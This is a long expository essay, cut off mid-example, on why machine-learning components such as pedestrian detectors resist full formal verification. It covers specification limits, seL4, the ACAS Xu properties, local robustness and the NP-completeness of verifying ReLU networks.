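# Why Machine-Learning Components Cannot Be Fully Verified, and the Design Uncertainty This Creates

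## What it means to verify a component, and what the claim says

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a software system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers use such components for tasks like recognising speech, reading medical scans and finding pedestrians in camera images. They can, at least in principle, write down what ordinary code must do and prove that it does it, but they usually cannot do this for an ML component. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) argued in *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* that this adds a new kind of uncertainty to software design. Whether they are right depends largely on what "verify" means and on what there is to verify against.

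### A perception system for a car

Serban and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car in which one camera feeds three ML components that interpret the scene ahead. Object detection draws a box around each object and attaches a label, such as "pedestrian", with a confidence score. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class. Depth estimation locates obstacles and the road surface. A planner uses all three outputs to choose the next manoeuvre, so if object detection misses a pedestrian, the planner can handle everything it receives correctly and still steer the car at that person.

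All three components are neural networks. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A training program sets the weights. It feeds the network labelled examples, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the component's behaviour is encoded in the weights, with no line of code describing what a pedestrian looks like.

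Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets side by side two networks small enough to work through on paper. Each takes two numbers, x and y, and has three ReLU units. The first computes

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The last two terms always come to y, and the first adds x − y whenever x is the larger, so the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The second network has the same layout but untidier weights, of the sort that training tends to leave behind:

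0.24·ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07.

For the inputs (3, 2) it gives 3.049, for (4, 9) it gives 9.026, and for (4, 93) it gives 92.79. It seems to return roughly the larger of its two inputs, but that is not obvious from the weights.

### Specification, verification, validation and testing

Suppose a customer wants a component that returns the larger of two numbers. Its intended functionality is what the customer wants it to do in use, whether or not anyone has written that down. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check the component against, such as "for all x and y between 0 and 100, the output lies within 1 of the larger input". Verification means showing that the component meets its specification. Formal verification proves this mathematically for every input the specification covers. Validation means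 checking that the specification, or the finished system, meets the actual need. A tolerance of 1 might be useless to this customer, for example, and a proof that the component meets the specification would not reveal that. Testing means running the component on chosen inputs and examining the outputs.

The untidy network passes on all three inputs above, but it violates the specification because it returns 107.9 for (100, 0). Someone who tested only pairs like (4, 9) would not discover the violation.

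On part of the range, though, an easy proof covers infinitely many cases at once. When y is at least as large as x and neither is negative, the third unit outputs zero and the other two pass their sums through unchanged. The network's output is then 0.9972y − 0.0048x + 0.07, which differs from y by at most 0.69 for inputs up to 100.

A neural network verifier is a program that automates this kind of reasoning. It takes a trained network and a stated property linking inputs to outputs, and searches for a proof or a counterexample. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property it is given. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns no answer about a property that holds. This is less serious than certifying a false property, which an unsound verifier can do.

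Nobody has captured the pedestrian detector's whole task in a sentence like "within 1 of the larger input." Designers are therefore unsure how the detector will behave in its operating conditions, the situations and inputs it will meet in use. Serban and colleagues divide this uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the training images show few people in wheelchairs, or few wet streets at night, the network may have learned the wrong rule for them, and more or better data could correct this. Stochastic uncertainty comes from random variation in the environment, such as noise in the camera signal, and more training data does not remove it. In practice, epistemic uncertainty does not disappear entirely either. Serban concedes in the doctoral thesis *Designing Robust Autonomous Systems* (2022) that tasks as complex as object recognition would need more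 data than anyone can collect.

### What a full proof looks like in ordinary software

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave only as an abstract specification allows. The specification describes, in logical terms, what the kernel does in response to every possible program request and hardware interrupt, but not how it does it.

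The method is refinement, which means showing that the abstract version of a system permits everything the detailed version does. Klein and colleagues put an intermediate, executable specification between the abstract one and the C code. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement carries over from step to step, so the C code refines the abstract specification. They checked the argument with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and malformed requests cannot subvert it. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result covers buggy and malicious programs too. An enormous space of possible inputs therefore does not by itself rule out proof.

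The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the rest spent on reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Much of the proof work went into invariants, facts that must hold before and after every kernel operation, such as that every reference in use points to an object of the right type. The work uncovered 144 defects in the C code, compared with 16 found earlier through student projects and a port to another processor. Many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, and many of these could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

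Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware work correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiled binary on some processor types, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, also extended the guarantees in August by proving that the kernel on 64-bit Arm processors stops programs from learning information without authorisation. Some assumptions cannot go away; for example, the theorem no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

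The record since 2009 is good evidence that the verification effort helped. The seL4 team reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code around it. The team still tests the verified parts to find out whether the specification describes what the developers meant. Klein and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the proof does not guarantee that users will get the behaviour they expect.

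Cost used to be the obvious reason so little software was verified this way, but AI lowered that cost in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, with AI agents helping to write about 1.6 million lines of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to produce about 6.5 million lines of proof for the library behind the Signal messaging protocol.

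Those 6.5 million lines rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions that people have to trust. Kaashoek and Zeldovich stress that they proved one precise theorem, not a vague claim that xv6 is free of bugs. Part of that theorem is that after a user types "echo hello world", the console may print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. AI agents can now do most of the tedious work of proof, but somebody still has to decide what the theorem should state. People can do this for a kernel, but it is much less clear that they can for a pedestrian detector. The 2020 claim is about this difficulty.

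### The claim and its origin

Serban and colleagues observe that earlier work on uncertainty in software design dealt mostly with uncertain parameters, which are quantities already in the designer's model whose values are unknown. They write that ML components add a new type of uncertainty, which stems from the "fundamental impossibility to fully verify" that these components can satisfy their intended functionality and can cope with stochastic events during operation. The perception system uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers), they say, because "no specification can be written for it" and other kinds of machine learning perform worse. Their method, MUDD, models how the uncertainty spreads through a design.

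The wording of the claim varies in ways that change its meaning. In the slides for the paper, Serban and colleagues say it is impossible to verify that ML components will *always* satisfy their intended functionality. In the thesis version, Serban first refers to an "incapacity to verify" and later to properties that are impossible to fully verify before deployment. An incapacity may only reflect the limits of current tools, whereas a fundamental impossibility would remain even with better ones. The word "fully" also leaves open how much partial verification can achieve, which may be more useful for a working engineer to know.

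The 2020 paper cites only one source for the strong version, Serban's four-page 2019 paper *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*. Serban introduces the term "inherent uncertainty" for the total uncertainty that comes from using ML components in a system, and lists nine challenges for safety.

Four of these concern the component itself. Networks are so complex and opaque that people struggle to explain them. Their output is a probability distribution over a large set of outcomes, so engineers cannot protect the system with simple range checks, as they might for a temperature reading. Most of the computation happens inside numerical libraries, so reading the source code reveals little. Because little of the component is explicitly designed, engineers have trouble tracing errors back to its requirements.

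Three more obstacles to verification concern evidence. Training assumes that the data a network receives in use will resemble its training data, and even small shifts can disrupt its behavior. The input space is too large to test fully. Serban calls formal verification "impossible or not scalable".

The remaining two are about protecting the rest of the system. When engineers train a network as one piece, from raw input to final output, they can do little to detect faults inside it beyond checking that it is still running. They also cannot easily back it up with a different kind of algorithm, because often only neural networks are accurate enough for the task, and a second network would tend to share the first one's weaknesses.

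This is a fair list of practical and conceptual obstacles, but it contains no impossibility theorem. Its single sentence on formal verification offers three alternatives: classic methods such as model checking, which exhaustively explores a system's possible states, are impossible because the input space is so large, or they work only on small models, or they need too much computation. If they work on small models, engineers can verify some networks. The large input space is also a weaker objection than it looks, because it only rules out checking cases one at a time. The seL4 proof covers more behaviours than anyone could enumerate, and so does the arithmetic for the two-number network.

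Elsewhere in the 2019 paper, Serban is more cautious than the later wording suggests. Serban writes that designers who can tolerate no uncertainty may choose a less powerful algorithm whose safety properties they can verify, but that doing this for complicated tasks is almost impossible "at the moment". This is a judgement about the state of the art in 2019, and nothing in the paper supports the later change to "fundamental". Serban's thesis later presented a way to simplify planners based on deep learning until they could be formally verified.

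### The argument in steps

The claim might be right all the same, because the two papers contain the makings of a better argument than the citation supplies. Serban and colleagues do not set it out in order, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The intended functionality of an ML component such as a pedestrian detector is not fully specified. Whatever people write down captures only part of what they want.
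2. The properties that people do manage to write down are hard to prove for networks of useful size.
3. Where a proof exists, it concerns an idealised mathematical model of the network and its inputs, and not the running system.
4. Testing cannot fill the gap, because the inputs that the component will meet in use far outnumber those that anyone can try, and may differ from them in kind.
5. A designer who uses the component must therefore commit to it while its function remains unproved.

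The claim that machine-learning components cannot be fully verified rests mainly on the lack of a full specification. Verifying a component means checking it against a specification, so if nobody can write down everything a detector should do, nobody can fully verify it, however fast verifiers become. This premise also best fits the word "fundamental". Bollig uses the example of telling dogs from cats. Writing down exactly when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who managed it would probably not need a neural network.

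The difficulty of proof is weaker support for the claim that ML components can never be fully verified, because proof can become easier, as it recently has for ordinary software. The gap between a proof and the running system does not by itself set ML components apart, because the seL4 proof also relies on a model of the hardware. To establish a difference in kind, one would have to show that the gap is much larger for a network that processes camera images of streets. Testing falls short of proof for ordinary code too, but engineers can turn to proof there when the stakes justify it. The conclusion about design uncertainty requires only that no proof is available when the designer has to decide, not that proof is impossible.

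## Intended functionality and the limits of written specifications

A verifier needs a statement to check, so the first premise depends on what people can write down about a task like pedestrian detection. Automotive safety researchers have tried to write such statements, and their attempts make it fairly clear what makes this difficult.

### Writing down "detect every pedestrian"

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treat a pedestrian detector as a function that takes an array of pixels and returns yes or no. They look for sufficient conditions, where anything that meets one is a pedestrian, and necessary conditions, where anything that fails one is not. A condition that was both necessary and sufficient would determine the correct answer for every input.

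Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and anyone whose head is behind a road sign. It also includes shop-window mannequins, which they would exclude with a separate rule about context. Their necessary condition is a height below eight feet, which rules out buses but not dogs or litter bins, and wrongly rules out a person on stilts. They claim only that both conditions hold with high likelihood, and they cite evidence from psychology that people need examples as well as rules to define everyday categories like this one.

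Adding more rules would not help much, because the component receives pixels, while the rules refer to body parts such as legs. The sufficient condition, written in logic, begins "there are parts l and l′ of the image such that Leg(l) and Leg(l′)". A program can check this only if somebody has defined Leg in terms of pixel brightness. Nobody has, and a leg under a long coat is no easier to define than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest replacing the formula with a deformable part model, a jointed outline of the body that a program can fit to an image. But such a model is partly learned from examples, so the specification would then contain a learned component with no specification of its own.

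Even if a team settles the definition, it must still decide which pedestrians count. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists what a requirement for pedestrian detection may have to cover: pose, movement, activity, lighting, degree of occlusion, variations in clothing and how crowded the street is. The team must set a boundary for each. If the detector must find anyone who is at least 30% visible, a child whose head shows above the bonnet of a parked car falls outside the requirement, though a careful driver would slow down for that child. If the threshold is 5%, the detector may have to recognise a person from one shoe.

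A specification also cannot require the detection of "every" pedestrian, since no camera can pick out everyone in fog or at any distance. Czarnecki and Salay would instead specify a detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay for each driving scenario, chosen to keep the risk of a crash reasonable. This is sensible, but an error rate is hard to specify because the danger depends on when the errors occur. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a detector misses a certain pedestrian in 1% of them, it misses 30 frames over 100 seconds. Scattered misses hardly matter, but 30 in a row leave the pedestrian undetected for a full second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. An error rate is also an average over some mix of streets, weather and people, and nobody can write down that mix either.

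A precise definition can also fail to capture the intended behaviour. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) gives the informal example that detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box around the pedestrian. A detector that always drew a box just beyond the edges of the image would meet this definition, but the car would never move. Limiting the size of the box could exclude such a detector, but the definition would still depend on the labelled box, which exists only where a person has drawn one.

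### Labelled examples in place of a specification

In practice, labelled images take the place of a written definition. Each label gives the right answer for a single input, so the set specifies the component's behaviour only on the inputs it contains. Salay and Czarnecki argue that this makes a training set a poor substitute for a specification, which is valuable for safety because it constrains a possibly infinite set of cases at once. A training set is always incomplete, nobody can guarantee that it is representative, and it tends to contain few dangerous situations because these are rare. Reproducing the training labels does not verify a network, since the training program adjusted it to do exactly that.

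They also estimated how this affects an engineer who follows ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which assumes complete safety requirements for each component. They weighted each of its recommended methods by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can understand the component's inner workings. If there is a specification but engineers can't understand the component's inner workings, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector based on a neural network has both problems.

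A finite set of examples also does not determine which rule the network should learn. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recounts a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic in which developers trained detectors on chest scans of Covid patients, with a common collection of children's scans as the healthy comparison group. The resulting networks distinguished adults from children. "Has Covid" and "is an adult" fitted the labels equally well, so even flawless labelling would not have prevented the mistake.

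*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) showed that this ambiguity remains when nothing is obviously wrong with the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same program. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They performed almost identically on ordinary test images, with an average accuracy of about 76% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the images, one of several "stress tests", average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. The copies had learned somewhat different rules, which the ordinary test did not reveal. The team found similar effects in medical imaging and language processing.

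ResNet-50 is an old network, so the experiment's numbers are weak evidence about current models. But many different functions still meet the requirement "score well on held-out examples". *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method that uses this fact. It trains one network with several output heads that must agree on the labelled data and disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting, then uses a few extra labels to choose among the heads. This works when the right rule is among the candidates. A person still has to supply more information about what the component is for, which confirms that the original labels were not enough.

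Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the 2020 essay *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* that a trained model is itself a specification, which the training program extracts from data much as an analyst extracts requirements from interviews. On this view, a wrong prediction is not a bug in the usual sense, because the model had no prior specification to violate. In practice, according to El-Soufi and Fleischmann's *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (2020), a wrong result from a correct implementation may mean that the model is the wrong one.

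Kästner's view makes it clear that measuring accuracy on test images is validation, and that a high score does not verify anything. Engineers can still verify the software that runs the network by proving that it multiplies and adds the weights correctly. But Kästner's view moves the specification problem without solving it. People can read an ordinary specification and object to it before anyone builds the system, whereas they cannot object to a specification made of millions of weights until they see what it does.

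### When a full specification exists

Some learned components have a complete specification, in the sense that it covers everything the customer needs. One example is the small network in *Verification of Neural Networks* that returns roughly the larger of two numbers. Its specification, "within 1 of the larger input", is complete in this sense for a customer who can accept the tolerance. Salay and Czarnecki use a stricter definition, in which a complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input and a partial one may allow several. The network's specification is only partial by that definition, but the argument about verification depends on whether the specification covers the customer's need.

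The specification can also be another program. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for stating properties of learned models. One of its examples requires two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other whenever their five input values are all between 0 and 1. An engineer who shrinks a network to fit a cheaper chip could use such a statement to show that the small version behaves like the large one, but the small version would also repeat any mistakes the large one makes.

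ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is a well-known example of using networks to copy a reference. Its designers computed a table of scores for the possible manoeuvres in each situation. The table took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. A specification can therefore require the networks to agree with the table to within a stated tolerance, at least at the points the table lists. Most verification work on ACAS Xu has used a different and much weaker specification.

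### Partial specifications: the ten ACAS Xu properties

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles describing its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and stated ten properties for these networks:

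| | Situation | Required behaviour | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than own aircraft | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 |
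| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 |

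These requirements are good because a pilot can read them and agree with them, and each covers infinitely many situations. Violations are also informative, as when Reluplex found a counterexample to the eighth requirement. Researchers still use the requirements to compare verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks.

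But the properties cover much less than their plain-language descriptions suggest. In the third property, "straight ahead and approaching" means a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft flying at roughly 1,000 feet per second or more. At 1,900 feet the property no longer applies, so a network could declare the same intruder clear of conflict without violating it. Six of the ten properties concern one network each. None compares the networks with the table they are supposed to reproduce, and none covers what happens as the aircraft turns, the geometry changes and a different network takes over, so a set of networks could satisfy all ten properties and still steer two aircraft into each other.

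Unlike a pedestrian detector's inputs, the five inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so the words in the requirements translate directly into inequalities. The grounding problem remains in the sensors and software that supply those inputs.

### Partial specifications for images

For images, most written requirements avoid naming the object. An invariant of a function F is a change g to the input that should not change the output, so F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of shifting an image one pixel to the right, which should not change a pedestrian's classification. An equivariant is a change that should produce a matching change in the output. If the image moves to the right, a detector's box should move with it. Other partial specifications restrict a network's output to a range or require it to be monotonic. For example, a network that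 estimates braking distance should never give a shorter distance for a higher speed when everything else stays the same.

Even the requirement that a one-pixel shift must not change the detector's answer is too strong if it applies to every image. Suppose each shift drops the pixels at the right edge and fills the gap on the left with black. If one shift never changes the answer, neither does any number of shifts, including enough to push the whole scene out of view and leave a black rectangle. Every image must therefore get the same answer as the black rectangle, so only a detector that always says yes or always says no can meet the requirement. The engineer meant "unless this moves the pedestrian out of the picture", but that exception brings back the undefined word "pedestrian".

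The most common partial specification, local robustness, escapes this problem by staying close to one chosen image. Alberti and colleagues write it as

∀x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) = f(x′),

which means that every input x′ within distance ε of the given input x gets the same answer as x. If one demanded this around every possible image, a chain of small steps would again connect any image to any other and force a constant answer, so verifiers check it around selected images. Alberti and colleagues explain its popularity by the difficulty of the alternative: for images and text, a specification of what the network should actually do is often impractical "if not impossible", while robustness is always well defined. It is well defined because it contains nothing about pedestrians. A detector that misses a person, and goes on missing that person under every small change to the image, is perfectly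 robust there.

Better languages for writing properties do not change this. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's standard format gained a new version in 2026 that can express nonlinear conditions and properties of several networks at once, which the older version could not. This helps engineers who know what they want to state, but they must still state it in terms of the networks' numerical inputs and outputs.

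Partial specifications are still useful. Salay and Czarnecki propose using them to choose training data and network types, guide training, check the finished network and catch some errors during operation. They aim for the strongest partial specification available, so that as little as possible of the component's behaviour depends on examples alone, though much of a pedestrian detector's behaviour still would.

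### Borrowing the standard from people or from the whole system

One way to get closer to the intended functionality is to measure what people can see. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start from the rule that a change to an image that does not affect a person's judgement should not affect the network's either. Checking this requires knowing how much change people tolerate. They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness, and measured the visible damage on a scale from 0 to 1. About 2,000 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. From the 80,000 answers, the researchers derived a threshold for each kind of change, beyond which human performance dropped significantly. For frost, the threshold was 0.84.

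The resulting requirement is that a network must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement, for consistency, is that the network should keep giving the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came very close. For ResNet-50 with added noise, estimated accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points. This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the network meets or violates the requirement.

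This is probably the most convincing attempt to write a requirement for machine vision that reflects what people want, and it covers much larger image changes than local robustness usually does. It is still partial. It compares a network's accuracy on altered images with the same network's accuracy on the originals, so a poor network can pass. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier that gets only a third of each set right satisfies the requirement. The thresholds are also specific to one task and one kind of image. The limit for frost, for example, was 0.61 on a second collection with much lower resolution. Because the requirement concerns averages over a collection of images, engineers can only estimate from samples whether a network meets it.

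In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept that some tasks of learned components are hard to formalise, and recommend starting with a specification of the whole system instead. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving" is a precise statement about positions and speeds. Engineers can then work backwards from this rule to find how large perception errors can be before the car breaks it. The paper also suggests using numerical requirements alongside yes-or-no ones, and inferring specifications from data where nobody can write them directly.

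Later work has made this concrete with perception contracts, which bound how far a perception component's output may differ from the truth. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that the widely used detectors Yolo and LaneNet have no error specifications. It assumes a controller that would keep the vehicle safe if perception were perfect, and seeks to correct the real detector's output so that the vehicle stays safe despite perception errors. The contract replaces "recognise pedestrians" with a requirement that engineers can state, but they still cannot check it from the camera image alone. The bound compares the detector's output with the true positions of objects, which engineers know in a simulator or on a prepared test track but a car on the road does not have. Perception contracts therefore reduce the specification problem, but part of it becomes the problem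 of finding evidence that the bound holds on the road.

None of this has become routine. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026), a paper for a requirements engineering conference in August, still describes the field as needing a systematic process for ML requirements.

### General assistants

A pedestrian detector has one task, whereas a general AI assistant is intended to help with nearly anything people ask, within limits. Developers describe this intended functionality in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. The Model Spec is not formal in the sense that verification requires, although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior".

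OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that as models take more consequential actions, they need to exercise good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version explains which instructions take priority when they conflict and how a model should use past conversations and other context to work out what people want. It also drops much of the old detailed style guidance.

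The revised Model Spec openly addresses its own incompleteness. Passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warn that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. In the example given, a user may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. The passages also say that the same approach applies to OpenAI's instructions, including those in the Model Spec itself. A model that departs from the letter of the document might therefore be violating it or interpreting it correctly, and someone has to judge which.

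More examples would help only to a limited extent. Mowshowitz thinks the document is solid overall, but complains that its five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers that do not teach a model, or a reader, what to do in hard cases. Training images have a similar gap, since they are plentiful for ordinary streets and scarce for dangerous ones. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised text. People can evidently recognise some failures to meet such a specification, but they cannot prove that there are none, because no procedure can determine for every conversation whether the model acted "with care".

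### Is conventional software any different?

A software engineer might ask why a neural network should be held to a higher standard than ordinary programs, whose requirements are also incomplete. Customers forget things, change their minds and leave the obvious unsaid, yet engineers still call ordinary programs such as seL4 verified.

Michael Jackson's *The World and the Machine* (1995), required reading in CMU's *Gathering Requirements* lecture slides on ML in production, explains why software can meet its specification and still not do what was intended. Requirements concern the world, but a program has contact only with its inputs and outputs, so engineers have to connect the two with assumptions about the environment, which can be wrong. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until sensors indicated that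 the aircraft was on the ground, by detecting either weight on both main legs of the landing gear or spinning wheels. One leg carried too little weight at first and the wheels slid on the water, so the systems came on several seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had met its specification, but the specification's test for being on the ground did not work in those conditions.

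"On the ground", like "pedestrian", thus had no exact definition in sensor readings. The Airbus engineers chose a substitute that they could define. The substitute failed, but because it was written down, other engineers could question it before the accident, investigators could find it afterwards, and the manufacturer could change it and know which behaviour would change. With a learned detector, training produces the substitute, which may be something nobody would have approved, such as "is an adult" for "has Covid". Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) draw the same contrast in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, writing that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process without fault. They exaggerate slightly when they add that conventional systems work as designed, but a conventional system does at least have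 a design that its outputs can be checked against.

Written specifications also differ in how much they leave out. The seL4 specification covers every program request and every interrupt, and the doubts are about whether it describes the right kernel. The written requirements available for a pedestrian detector do not define what it should do with most of the images it will receive.

Neither difference comes from learning itself. If a programmer wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, with thousands of rules about edges and colours, nobody could verify that it finds every pedestrian either, because the definition would still be missing. And a network trained to return the larger of two numbers has a specification as clear as any ordinary software's. The obstacle comes from the task, but it looks like a property of ML components because people mostly use them for tasks they cannot specify. The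 premise therefore holds for most components that designers worry about, including all three in the perception system of Serban and colleagues, but not for ML components in general.

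## The computational difficulty of proving a written property

The argument's next premise is that even written properties, such as those researchers have specified for ACAS Xu, are hard to prove for networks of useful size. How hard depends a good deal on the property, and can be stated using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need.

### The question a verifier has to settle

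A verifier takes a network N, a region of allowed inputs and a region of forbidden outputs, with both regions defined by linear inequalities. It must decide whether any input x in the allowed region produces an output N(x) in the forbidden region. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, call this the reachability problem. The property holds if no such input exists, and any such input is a counterexample.

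The third ACAS Xu property fits this form. Its input region is a set of ranges for distance, angles and speeds. Its forbidden region, defined by four inequalities, is where "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores. Local robustness also fits. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the allowed images form a box around the original, and the verifier checks for each wrong label whether the network assigns it to any image in the box.

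The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Without them, the network would compute a single linear function, and checking the property would mean solving a linear program, which is to determine whether any point satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Computers do this efficiently. A ReLU unit is either active, when it passes its sum on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Fixing the state of every unit would make the network linear again, but the correct states are not known in advance, and n units have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

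The untidy three-unit network that returns roughly the larger of two numbers has eight combinations. For inputs between 0 and 100, only three of them occur:

- When y is at least x, the first two units are active and the third is not.
- When y is smaller than x but more than about 0.09x, all three are active.
- When y is smaller still, the second unit switches off.

The earlier arithmetic proof covers the first case, and the same error bound holds in the second. In the third case, the output is 1.0783x − 0.9511y + 0.07, which explains the violation at (100, 0). Solving three small linear problems is therefore enough to decide whether the property holds.

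This method always finishes, so the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every instance correctly. Bollig proves the same for a much richer language of properties, including ones that compare several ReLU networks. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to go through one at a time.

### What NP-complete means

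Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give efficient algorithms for all of them, including many scheduling and packing problems that people have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

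Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. To show membership in NP, they used the counterexample itself as evidence, since it can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and that it only counts as short evidence if those numbers can be written in a reasonable amount of space, which Katz and colleagues had not shown. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of the active units as evidence. Given that list, a linear program either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists with that combination of active units. Their argument also supplies the missing bound on the size of the numbers.

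### A logical formula written as a network

To prove the other half, that reachability is as hard as anything in NP, one translates a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A small example is

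(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

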